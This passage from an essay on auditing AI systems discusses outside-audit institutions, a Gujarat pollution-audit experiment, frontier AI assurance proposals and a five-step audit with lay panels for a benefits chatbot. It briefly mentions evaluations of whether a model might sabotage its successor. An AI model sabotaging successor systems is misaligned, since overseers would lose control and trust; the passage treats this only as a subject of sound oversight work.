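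### Combining the two

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, looked to finance, medicine and environmental protection for ways to make outside audits effective. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account, and that much depends on the institutions around them. Its proposals include a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and set standards for their work. Accredited auditors could then have a right of access that didn't depend on being on good terms with the company.

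The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit than those working under the old system, and the plants went on to pollute less.

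Measuring smoke is simpler than judging whether a model might sabotage its successor, and a second team cannot easily repeat a four-month assessment. But the finding on how auditors are chosen and paid applies quite directly to Anthropic and Accenture. It also supports Anthropic's own view that the money for audits should come from a pool.

Plans for auditing frontier AI are moving in a similar direction. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that could detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Under the EU's AI Act, governments can appoint organizations called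 notified bodies to check some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones such as facial recognition. The makers of most other high-risk systems, including those for welfare and hiring, will check their own.

None of these plans gives laypeople much of a role. Transluce says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", but it is up to others to connect the two. For the benefits chatbot, a combined audit might run as follows:

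1. Claimants and advisers report wrong answers. The oversight board looks for patterns in these reports when it chooses what to audit.
2. The board assigns an auditor and pays her from a fund to which every supplier contributes.
3. The auditor asks the adviser which situations to test. She then uses the logs and the contractor's instructions to find the cause and count the people affected.
4. A panel that includes claimants decides which errors are worse, and whether the agency should use a chatbot for this purpose at all.
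5. A regulator orders the agency to correct the fault and contact those it misled. The adviser repeats her original questions to check the correction.

Every step except the second involves lay judgement. The first and third draw on what people know about their own lives, and the fourth is a decision about values. The last step requires no special knowledge, so anyone who has the original questions and does not work for the agency can do it.

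The same division is harder to arrange for unreleased models, because laypeople cannot supply the cases or repeat the tests. They can still help decide what is acceptable. METR and Anthropic were making a technical estimate when they agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. The people who would bear the consequences should decide whether that risk is low enough, and whether a company that may have crossed its own warning threshold should slow down. A panel could consider these questions without seeing trade secrets, if the evaluators were free to tell it how large they thought the risk was and how sure they were.
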